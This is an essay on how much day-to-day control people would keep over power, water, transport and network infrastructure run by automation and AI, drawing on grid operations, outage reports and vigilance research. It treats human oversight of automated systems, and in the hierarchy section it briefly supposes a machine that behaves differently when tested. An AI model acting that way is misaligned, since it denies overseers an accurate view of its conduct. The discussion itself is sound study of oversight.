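# What people would still do day to day if machines ran society's infrastructure

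## How infrastructure is run now and which human roles are in question

Infrastructure consists of the systems that deliver power, water, transport, communications and similar services. For most of their history, people controlled these systems directly, deciding when to open a valve, set a signal or start a generator. Automatic equipment has been taking over those decisions for about a century, beginning with the fastest and most repetitive. Operators are now adding newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data or works with ordinary language, to the control rooms where staff oversee the automatic equipment. In a fully delegated network, machines would operate the equipment and also manage the machines that operate it. Would people still have a regular part in running such a network, and what would they do?

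People's role in running infrastructure can involve a task, influence or a paid job. These are separate, so an argument that people will keep one doesn't show that they will keep the others. Somebody who watches a screen all night but can't change what appears on it has a task without influence. A legislator can influence energy policy by voting on it twice in a decade, with no weekly task. A householder who decides when the washing machine runs has a little of both, but isn't paid for it. A network could even employ many people in nominal roles, which exist on paper but give their holders no practical influence on the outcome.

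The answer also depends on which decisions are involved. In a power grid, for example, machines took over some decisions generations ago but have never made others.

### Who decides what in a power grid

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. When supply and demand don't match, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its target (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe), and a large enough drift makes generators disconnect to prevent damage. Several layers of control prevent this, from fast, simple local ones to slower ones that cover the whole system and longer periods ahead.

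Electrical protection works in milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part. When a tree falls across a line and the current surges, a relay (a device that measures the current and compares it with a limit) signals a circuit breaker to open, typically within about a tenth of a second. All the human judgement in this layer comes beforehand, when engineers choose the relay's settings and technicians test it on a schedule.

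Balancing supply and demand on the grid takes seconds. Governors on the generators raise or lower output as the frequency moves, and a central program, automatic generation control, sends corrections to power plants every few seconds. Here too, machines decide within settings that people choose. New kinds of demand are making it harder for people to intervene. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, published a guideline on very large electricity users. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC had seen such customers cut their consumption, or swing it up and down, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, from the regional body that oversees reliability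 in Texas, identifies these users as data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other industrial sites.

People and software already share dispatch, the minute-by-minute work that most people picture when they think of a control room. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) coordinates about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). About every five minutes, an optimisation program calculates the cheapest safe level of output for each unit and sends the instructions. Operators monitor the system and handle problems the program cannot resolve, such as a line that is about to be overloaded.

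That remaining work is skilled. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. Their team includes staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air navigation service. Grid engineers can reconnect the network differently, change which plants generate, draw on batteries or limit consumption. They look for a remedy by hand, test it in a simulation and rely a good deal on experience, with few automated assistants. Every such decision has what Mussi and colleagues call a last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in twenty minutes and a power plant needs twelve to change its output, the operator has eight minutes to choose that remedy. After that, only faster remedies are left, and once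 those run out, the protection layer acts automatically.

Scheduling covers the coming days. Generating companies submit offers, a market program selects the plants that will run the next day, and staff decide which equipment may go out of service for maintenance. At the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, engineers check each maintenance request against other records and run simulations before it enters the plans. Two of its staff, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, compare this process to airport security in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* and call it repetitive and time-consuming. They add that CAISO could technically let every request flow straight through to the systems that use it, but it keeps people in the process because an unchecked error can cause trouble in real time. The role is therefore less secure than it would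 be if it were technically necessary.

Investment and policy decisions take years. Companies decide what to build, regulators decide which costs customers can be charged for, and legislatures decide how much pollution or blackout risk to accept. Software supplies forecasts, but people make the decisions. They often issue guidance instead of binding rules, such as NERC's voluntary guideline on large electricity users.

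### Supervisory control and the degrees of automation

The middle layers use supervisory control, in which a machine runs a process while a person sets its targets, watches it and can change its behaviour. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did most to develop the idea, described operators who program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself measures the process and corrects it. In one form of supervisory control, the process runs indefinitely and a person occasionally checks and adjusts it, as with automatic generation control. In the other, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits, as when an operator orders a remote substation to complete a switching sequence.

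In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank also set out the scale engineers usually use to describe how much a computer does. The version now most often quoted has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before going ahead. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides it should at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

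Different parts of a grid operate at different levels of this scale. A relay that opens a breaker and raises an alarm in the control room works at about level 7. An engineer looking for a way to relieve an overloaded line, using a simulator that only tests the engineer's own ideas, works near level 1. The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person acts, but from level 6 the machine's choice goes through unless somebody stops it in time. A supervisor who is too distracted or overloaded to respond therefore in effect consents to it.

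A coarser set of terms, which spread through the debate over autonomous weapons, classifies automation by what a person has to do. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person starts or approves the action. For example, a planned line outage in California waits for staff to approve it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself but a person can stop it, which is roughly the position of an operator watching the five-minute dispatch. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part, as when a relay trips. Any large grid normally uses all three arrangements at once. The terms don't specify how many layers of machine decision-making separate the person from the equipment. Each layer counts as one step from direct control.

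### What AI does in control rooms so far

Most of the automation that acts on the grid is old, and much of it is simple. Newer AI is used mainly to advise on the slower layers of grid control.

In an August 2025 account, ERCOT described two forecasting tools already in use, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for the consumption of large flexible customers. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. It traced most of these errors to faulty data going into the dispatch program, and its existing rule-based checks could miss some for more than six months. It listed language models that would recommend actions to operators in an emergency only as a potential use. The obstacles it cited include incomplete and scattered data, staff with little training in machine learning, security rules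 that limit cloud computing, and experts' reluctance to trust a recommendation whose reasoning they cannot follow.

CAISO has gone a little further, with a pilot that applies a language model to those maintenance requests. The tool, Genie, made by the software company OATI, is meant to flag anomalies in new requests, answer typed questions with references to past cases, and recommend next steps. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan state that its suggestions remain advisory and that operators keep the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators spent the summer of 2025 testing Genie's four software agents one at a time, because such systems can confidently produce falsehoods. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* lists the pilot among that year's work on the control room.

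One reason to give grid operators such help is the number of alarms they face. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, notes that even regular weather can set off a great many. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to test decision aids for wildfires, hurricanes and attacks, though in a laboratory operations centre. A PNNL researcher says in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* that the aim is to support human oversight without overwhelming the operators.

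In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) found that American utilities were still using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work as late as October 2026. Uneven results and outputs that nobody could audit kept them from using it for more. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. That obstacle matters more in the long run than a shortage of trained staff, because hiring can fix the shortage.

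The most prominent new system is in air traffic control. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at the three main airports around Washington. According to the FAA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the platform uses 200 data streams to make recommendations about schedules and the use of airspace. Controllers still keep aircraft apart. The FAA says its staff review every recommendation and managers at each control facility can decline one, in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

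This is level 4 on paper but harder to place in practice. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said at the launch that the agency was already making "subtle trajectory changes", so the advice was affecting flights from the first day. Whether the staff who review it are deciding anything depends on how often they reject a suggestion, and on whether they have the time and information to do so. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not speak to its effect on the workforce. The FAA is also thousands of certified controllers short, and overworked reviewers are the most likely to approve suggestions without proper scrutiny.

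Elsewhere in transport, people were still making decisions with less help than outsiders might expect. Mussi and colleagues report that air traffic supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, using information scattered across several platforms. Staff in railway control centres monitor traffic around the clock and change a train's speed, route or platform when something goes wrong, sometimes within minutes. The railways are exploring two alternatives. In one, an assistant and a dispatcher propose and check solutions together. In the other, the software detects the problem, decides on a new schedule and carries it out. Dispatchers would then supervise the software instead of making the decisions themselves, reviewing its performance and adjusting things such as which trains take priority.

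AI that acts without waiting for approval already exists, mostly at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that shift consumption to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Shifting consumption improved reserves but hardly changed prices. These results come from a model, and errors in building controls do far less harm than errors in a grid control room. In a separate set of simulations, RAND found that overall performance began to slip as more of the grid's operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to interpret the others' unexpected moves. A person supervising without AI might well have the same trouble.

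### Day-to-day work and the five roles

Work is day-to-day when it is recurring, expected and part of somebody's week. Checking maintenance requests qualifies, even though the load peaks in spring and autumn, and so does a shift at a dispatch desk. Approving a new transmission line is occasional work for most people involved. On 15 February 2021, record cold pushed electricity demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts, by Kroposki's figures, compared with 67 for an extreme winter peak, and ERCOT's operators ordered power cuts to keep the grid from collapsing. Such decisions matter a great deal but are too rare to fill a working week. Preparing for them is regular work, because training, drills and time on call recur every month whether or not an emergency comes. If people were needed only in a crisis, they could therefore still have a good deal of regular work, or almost none, depending on how seriously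 the system's operator took preparation.

One person on shift today often holds several roles at once, watching the system, stepping in and signing for the result. Automation can remove one of these and leave the others, so each needs its own test:

- Monitoring is watching a working system in order to notice when something is wrong.
- Intervention is changing, overriding or stopping what a machine is doing, on a person's own initiative or at the machine's request (remote staff who help stranded robotaxis already do this).
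- Repair is mending the equipment, along with keeping up the manual fallback: the equipment, staff and skill needed to run a system by hand when its automation fails.
- Setting aims is deciding what the machines should achieve, and what they may sacrifice to achieve it.
- Answering for results is bearing the responsibility, in law or before the public, when the service fails or does harm.

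## What it means to be two steps from direct control

The phrase "two steps from direct control" has no established definition in engineering or in writing about AI, but we can make it a usable measure by counting the layers of machine decision-making.

In a town's water utility, for example, a valve lets water from a hilltop reservoir into the mains. At zero steps from direct control, a worker reads a pressure gauge and opens the valve. This is still direct control if she presses a button that starts a motor two miles away, because she decides when the valve moves. At one step, she sets a target pressure, say 4 bar at the edge of town, and a controller continually adjusts the valve to keep the gauge reading close to it. She watches, and changes the target when she needs to.

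At two steps from direct control, a water utility has forty automatic controllers on its valves, pumps and treatment tanks, and another program manages them. That program sets each controller's target, retunes any controller that overreacts, and shifts work between pumps before a heatwave. The worker tells the managing program what the town needs: a minimum pressure everywhere, a reserve for the fire service, and the lowest electricity bill that allows both. She may go a year without choosing a valve's position or a controller's target.

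The count describes one person's relation to one piece of equipment, so it can change during a shift. If the same worker drives out to free a jammed valve with a wrench, she is at zero steps while she does it. The count includes only machines, so it doesn't rise for a director who gives her orders, although her judgement comes between him and the valve. It also doesn't measure how much each machine decides, which Sheridan's ten levels describe. At the same distance, the worker has far less say if the managing program acts unprompted than if it waits for her approval before every change.

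Some people already work two steps from direct control. Every five minutes, a dispatch program sends instructions to power plants, whose own controllers adjust the flow of fuel and steam. When a plant follows those instructions automatically, an operator watching the dispatch is at least two steps from the plant's valves. In a fully delegated network, this would be the normal position, and the upper layer of machines could also reconfigure or replace the lower one.

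### Two layers down, two moves back

Two layers of machine decisions separate the worker from the valve, which sounds like a loss. But it also sounds reassuring that she can get the valve back in only two steps, by overriding the managing program and then operating the valve herself.

She has to stop the automation before she closes the valve by hand. Otherwise, the controller will detect the falling pressure and reopen the valve, or the managing program will make up the flow from another pump.

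Whether two moves are enough depends first on time. Suppose a burst main will empty the reservoir in thirty minutes, and the valve that would isolate the main is a twenty-minute drive away. The worker has ten minutes to notice the burst, conclude that the managing program is handling it badly, and set off. Each extra layer of machines can use up some of those minutes, because she has to work out which machine is at fault before she can override it.

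She also needs to know what to do once she has control. The managing program may have rerouted the flow since she last looked, so a valve she remembers as minor now feeds the hospital. Her skill may also have faded if she hasn't run the system by hand for years.

A worker who knows how to take control may still lack the authority to do it. On a night shift, she may need permission from a manager who is asleep, or a password that only the software's supplier holds. She also needs a working route to the equipment. If a utility replaces its hand-operated valves with ones that accept only network commands, the second step is impossible whenever the network is down, even though she is still nominally two steps from control.

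### How much of an intention gets through

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) gives a simple economic model of what happens to instructions as they pass down through layers of management. In this model, companies don't grow without limit because the people at the top lose some control with every rank they add.

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Orders going down a company and reports coming up become distorted in a similar way. He also quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought the heads of large authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

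van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model in full. Let *a* be the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, somewhere between 0 and 1. Assume that *a* is the same at every rank, and that whatever one rank loses, no later rank recovers. An organisation with *n* levels then carries out *a* to the power *n* − 1 of what the person at the top intended. The exponent is one less than the number of levels because it counts the handovers between them.

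In the water utility, the worker instructs a managing program, which instructs the controllers, so the worker is two steps from direct control. If each step preserves a share *a* of the worker's intent, then with *n* layers of machines below the worker, the share carried out is *a* to the power *n*. Two steps deliver 81 percent of what the worker intended if *a* is 0.9, and 49 percent if *a* is 0.7. These values are illustrative, not measured. As an example of such a loss, the worker might want good pressure at the top of the hill, but the managing program might aim for a good average across the town, and the controllers might meet that average by wearing out the pumps.

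Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up in proportion to the length of the chain rather than multiply. Over two steps, the difference is slight when the losses are small. Two losses of 10 percent leave 80 percent if they add and 81 if they multiply. Two losses of 30 percent leave 40 percent if they add and 49 if they multiply, so adding gives the worse result.

Marris and Mueller's stronger claim was that effective monitoring can stop errors from building up, so that an organisation could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, because no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their objection is a good one for a chain in which everyone hears only from the person directly above, but a utility can be built so that the worker also reads a gauge at the top of the hill, compares it with what she asked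 for, and corrects the managing program. Each correction recovers some of what was lost between the layers, provided the reading reaches her without passing through the program it is meant to check.

Political scientists have argued over the same arithmetic. In the 1970s, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied together the chances that a US federal programme would win each of the many approvals it needed. The result made it puzzling that any programme succeeded. Bowen's *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) reached a much more optimistic conclusion by allowing for persistence and for approvals that affect one another.

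Retrying helps in the utility too. If each layer has a 70 percent chance of carrying out an order correctly, and the worker notices each failure and can retry once per layer, the chance for each layer rises to 91 percent and the chance that both succeed rises from 49 to 83 percent. But a second try helps only if the first failure was bad luck. A program that misinterpreted an order will probably misinterpret it again, and two layers that run on the same software may make the same mistake, so that neither catches the other's error.

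Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities that Pressman and Wildavsky used. The same objection would apply to any precise value of *a* for a control room.

A deeper problem, Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, is that Williamson's model doesn't explain where the losses come from. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz offered an explanation in 1978. In their model, people slack off when nobody is checking and lose pay when a supervisor catches them. If employees can't predict the checks, the owner can motivate supervisors the same way supervisors motivate workers, and can repeat this at every rank without the losses accumulating. If employees know when each check is coming, they work only while it lasts, and the owner's limited time limits the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard the optimistic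 result as mathematically refuted, but Mookherjee describes later models that reach it under more realistic assumptions.

Docked pay has no obvious equivalent for a pump controller. The part about checks applies better, at least to any machine that behaves differently during a test. A supervisor would learn more about such a machine from surprise inspections than from scheduled ones.

In Williamson's framework, an extra step can improve control. A manager with too many subordinates controls each of them less well, so there is a trade-off between the number of layers and the number of subordinates per manager. Suppose the worker supervised all forty controllers herself and had so little time for each that *a* fell to 0.6. If she added a managing program and *a* was 0.9 at both handovers, the controllers would carry out 81 percent of what she intended, instead of 60 percent. But in Williamson's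 account, a superior who takes on more gives up detail about each part, and the worker will need that detail if she ever has to take over.

The average share of intentions carried out also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. An average of 0.9 could describe a system that is always slightly wrong, or one that works perfectly for nine days and fails completely on the tenth. Automation that people trust with a water supply will probably fail rarely but badly. When it does, it will carry out almost none of what people intend, and the outcome will depend on whether they can take back control.

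### Two failures in communications networks

On 4 October 2021, the services of Facebook, now Meta, went down for about six hours. Richard (2022) recounts the outage in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk for the company. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess capacity on the backbone, the fibre network that joins its data centres, had disconnected the whole network. An automatic audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

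A safety feature then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop advertising themselves to the internet when they can't reach a data centre, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all did this at once. They were still running, but the rest of the internet couldn't find them.

Only an automatic check stood between that command and Facebook's routers, so the network was about one step away. Restoring it took many more steps. The normal connection to the data centres and the separate "out-of-band" connection were both down, and many of the tools engineers used to diagnose outages had stopped working because they relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where they had to get through security designed to keep intruders out and work on routers that are hard to modify even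 in person.

Facebook's staff also could not turn everything on at once. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden surge could have harmed the electrical systems. Staff restored the load in stages, which they had practised in "storm drills", where the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. Facebook concluded that tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but a power company that supplies hospitals might not be able to accept it.

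The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, on 19 and 20 October 2025 is closer to a true two-step case, because one program there directs others. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that services the size of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the servers that distribute incoming traffic and periodically writes a new plan for sending traffic to them. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the latest plan. An engineer who supervises the Planner is therefore two steps from the records.

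That night one Enactor fell unusually far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but this was no longer true by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another Enactor had just finished applying the newest plan and was deleting obsolete ones. It deleted the old plan that was now in use, so the address no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not correct the error.

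The trouble with DynamoDB began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers found the cause 50 minutes later. Staff had to correct it by hand. They repaired some of their internal tools, which had also failed, and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

By then the failure had spread to other automation. The program that manages the region's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to a growing queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they cut the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which solved that problem by 5:28. Later in the morning, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service, until staff switched off the automatic failover at 9:36. The event lasted more than fourteen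 hours. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

Both cases partly support the reassuring reading, since people did get their systems back. But the number of steps was a poor guide to how hard recovery would be. AWS engineers restored records two steps away in under three hours, while Facebook's needed about six to recover from a failure only one step away, mostly because AWS staff could still reach enough of their systems to begin repairs and Facebook's had to travel. The lack of an established procedure for the server-management program probably slowed AWS too, but that program was working again by 5:28. Engineers spent most of the next nine hours clearing a backlog of network updates, dealing with the faulty health checks and gradually lifting the limits on new work.

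These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in making their recoveries look competent. The software at fault also followed fixed rules, so AWS could later reconstruct the order of events. One expert told Wilden that most American utilities could not do that for an AI system's actions. Engineers trying to override a learned system might therefore take much longer than 50 minutes to find out what went wrong.

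### Ministers, citizens and the people in between

A minister responsible for water has probably never opened a valve. A department, a regulator, a company board and several grades of staff separate the minister from the pipes, and voters are further away still. Democracies have managed at that distance, so it isn't clear why two layers of machines should matter.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, uses a version of this argument to counter alarm about AI. Laws, prices and bureaucracies already coordinate what millions of people do. Humans control these systems, though no individual does so directly, and AI is only a recent addition to them. When enough people dislike the results, they can change the rules through public policy, though slowly and imperfectly.

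*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) describes how a bureaucracy reduces the world to entries on forms, a market to prices and a computer to bits, and how each then looks for patterns in what is left. All three can be opaque to the people they affect. Danzig suggests that societies should control evolving machines much as they control junior officials, who are assessed repeatedly through probation and audits, and who gain responsibility or lose their posts according to how they perform. A water utility could similarly let its managing program run one district for a year before it runs the town.

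The usual reply is that the layers below a minister are people, who can refuse an order, report it to outsiders or explain why it is a bad idea. Fisher (2025) bases his case for reforming democracy on this in *Liberty by Design*. Institutions often stay within the law because employees might refuse an unethical task or expose it. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. Companies and governments also depend on human labour, so they fail if enough people walk out. Fisher argues that these restraints disappear once an institution is fully automated, and power may then rest with its leaders alone.

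In Williamson's terms, though, a refusal is a loss of control. If a mayor orders the utility to cut off a district that voted against him and the valve crew refuses, a smaller share of his intentions is carried out, and everyone else is better off. Human layers protect the public partly because they transmit orders badly. Machines that raised *a* to nearly 1 would give the person at the top more control and remove that protection. The reply is therefore a strong argument about abuse of power, but it does much less to show that a well-meaning minister would lose control by replacing officials with machines.

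The case for human intermediaries over machines is even weaker on reporting and explaining, because people in hierarchies often do neither. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole (1986) in which a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence from the owner, who then has to pay the supervisor extra to be honest. Boulding's executives had a false picture of the world because of what their human subordinates told them. A machine that logs every action could provide a more reliable account than a frightened official, provided that somebody independent can read the log.

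Engineers can also build the managing program to refuse some orders, such as any instruction to cut off a hospital. But whoever controls the software decides what it refuses, and can change that for every copy at once. A mayor who wants a valve crew to act illegally has to persuade each member separately, and any one of them may call a journalist. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to oversee the executive, which would give the power to refuse to different people instead of abolishing it.

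The other difference is that machines act faster. Danzig notes that the controls on bureaucracies and markets developed alongside them over centuries, and that machines will allow less time to reflect and react. When officials carry out a bad policy over several months, a minister has time to hear complaints and reverse it, but two Enactors emptied DynamoDB's address before anyone could have objected.

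The Internet Governance Project also finds it reassuring that machines have an on-off switch and that people set their objectives. But reaching the switch can take a long time, as Facebook's engineers found. In a water system, switching the machines off is only the first step, because the town still needs water and somebody has to supply it by other means.

### Control as getting what one wants

So far, control has meant directing equipment, closely or at a distance. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this is the wrong emphasis. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer with a fine harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On their view, people can keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling the machines that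 provide it.

This makes the number of steps look much less important. A householder wants clean water at the tap and has no wish to operate a valve. If the water is clean and always there, two layers of machines may have given her more of what she wants than a crew with wrenches did. Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels and belongs to particular people. A utility worker can lose control of valve positions while the town keeps control of its water supply. A utility could also run its machines exactly as it liked while the townspeople had no say over the price or quality of their water.

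Their definition requires whoever is in control to be able to change goals after setting them. The system that pursues those goals needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and parts whose own goals fit the larger one. The system must also be reliable when things go wrong, so whenever the machines can't recover by themselves, it again matters whether people have the time, knowledge, authority and a working route to intervene.

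The definition also excludes anything that would happen without action. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity doesn't control the sunrise, however reliably it comes. The definition doesn't exclude water from machines that people have set to work, because the machines act on their behalf. But if the machines went on supplying water on terms that nobody could change, the townspeople would have essentially no control over it, even if the price, quality and pressure suited most of them most of the time.

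## Monitoring: whether watching machines is a job people can do

Monitoring looks like the easiest role for people to keep, because a machine that does all the work leaves somebody free to watch it. In the town's water utility, the worker is monitoring when she watches the pressure readings, intervening when she overrides a controller, and verifying when she compares last night's pump log with what she asked the managing program to do. She can verify finished work against a standard when she is fresh, but monitoring goes on for as long as the system runs, and there is usually nothing to find.

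### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the best-known case that people are badly suited to monitoring. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Part of that job is to check that the automatic system is working, and to take over or call someone more experienced if it isn't. A good system rarely fails, so the operator spends the shift waiting for something unlikely. Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little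 happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen nothing go wrong for months probably won't. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also called monitoring an impossible task for a reason that would apply even to an operator who never got tired. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If engineers can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer will apply them faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement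 wasn't good enough, it is unclear what qualifies the operator to judge even that.

People can monitor a system when its results are easy to read, so "impossible" is too strong in those cases. A worker who could never schedule forty pumps can still see that the top of the hill has no water. But automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a main develops a slow leak, the controllers run the pumps harder and the pressure reading stays normal until the pumps reach their limit and the pressure collapses. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to check their own control actions for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

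She also thought monitoring was among the worst kinds of job, very boring and very responsible at once. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. (Her warning that skills fade without practice belongs with repair and manual fallback.)

### What the vigilance experiments measured

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose hand moved in regular steps and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, sessions lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people made mistakes.

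*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that performance reliably declined after the first half hour, for sounds as well as sights. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling staff to be more careful after a missed alarm may not help.

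Psychologists still disagree about what declines. It may be sensitivity, how well the watcher can tell a real signal from a false one, or the criterion, how sure the watcher has to be before reporting anything. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in the 1960s that watchers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate add that people may look away or daydream. A count of missed signals can't distinguish between these explanations, a problem that *Beyond detection rate* also raises. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a utility whose staff have grown reluctant to report doubtful signs can tell them that it welcomes false alarms, but that won't help staff who have stopped looking.

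Rarity also matters. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and in 2 to 36 percent of rows one disk, the target, was slightly larger. People made more correct reports and more false alarms when targets were more common. Even at 2 percent, a target appeared about every 100 seconds, whereas serious faults in a control room may be months apart. The laboratory results could therefore understate the problem.

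Mackworth's experiment could overstate how hard it is to stay attentive in today's control rooms. His subjects had nothing to do but watch a dial, whereas grid operators also relieve overloaded lines and check maintenance requests. These tasks break up the watch much as a telephone call did in his experiment. But utilities hope to automate these tasks next, and the more of them machines take over, the more the operator's job will resemble that of Mackworth's subjects.

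People who hand over a task also lose track of what the machine is doing and take longer to decide what to do when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and its severity depends partly on how much of the task the person keeps. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with thirty people, divides a control task into watching displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, any of which a machine can take over. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who in one condition still decided when to fire. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring part of their work in that condition than under full automation, and they made fewer tracking errors with either form of automation than by hand. So people seem to watch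 better when they still have something to do, which is a reason to leave them some decisions even if a machine could make them all.

### People who supervise AI

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over evidence that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A person monitoring a machine is most exposed to errors of omission, since the machine gives no prompts most of the time.

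The clearest numbers are on errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82 and 46 percent, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

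Nobody would install a grid tool that was wrong 30 percent of the time, but people would probably be less suspicious of one that made fewer errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI advice. The FAA staff who review SMART's recommendations face a similar risk.

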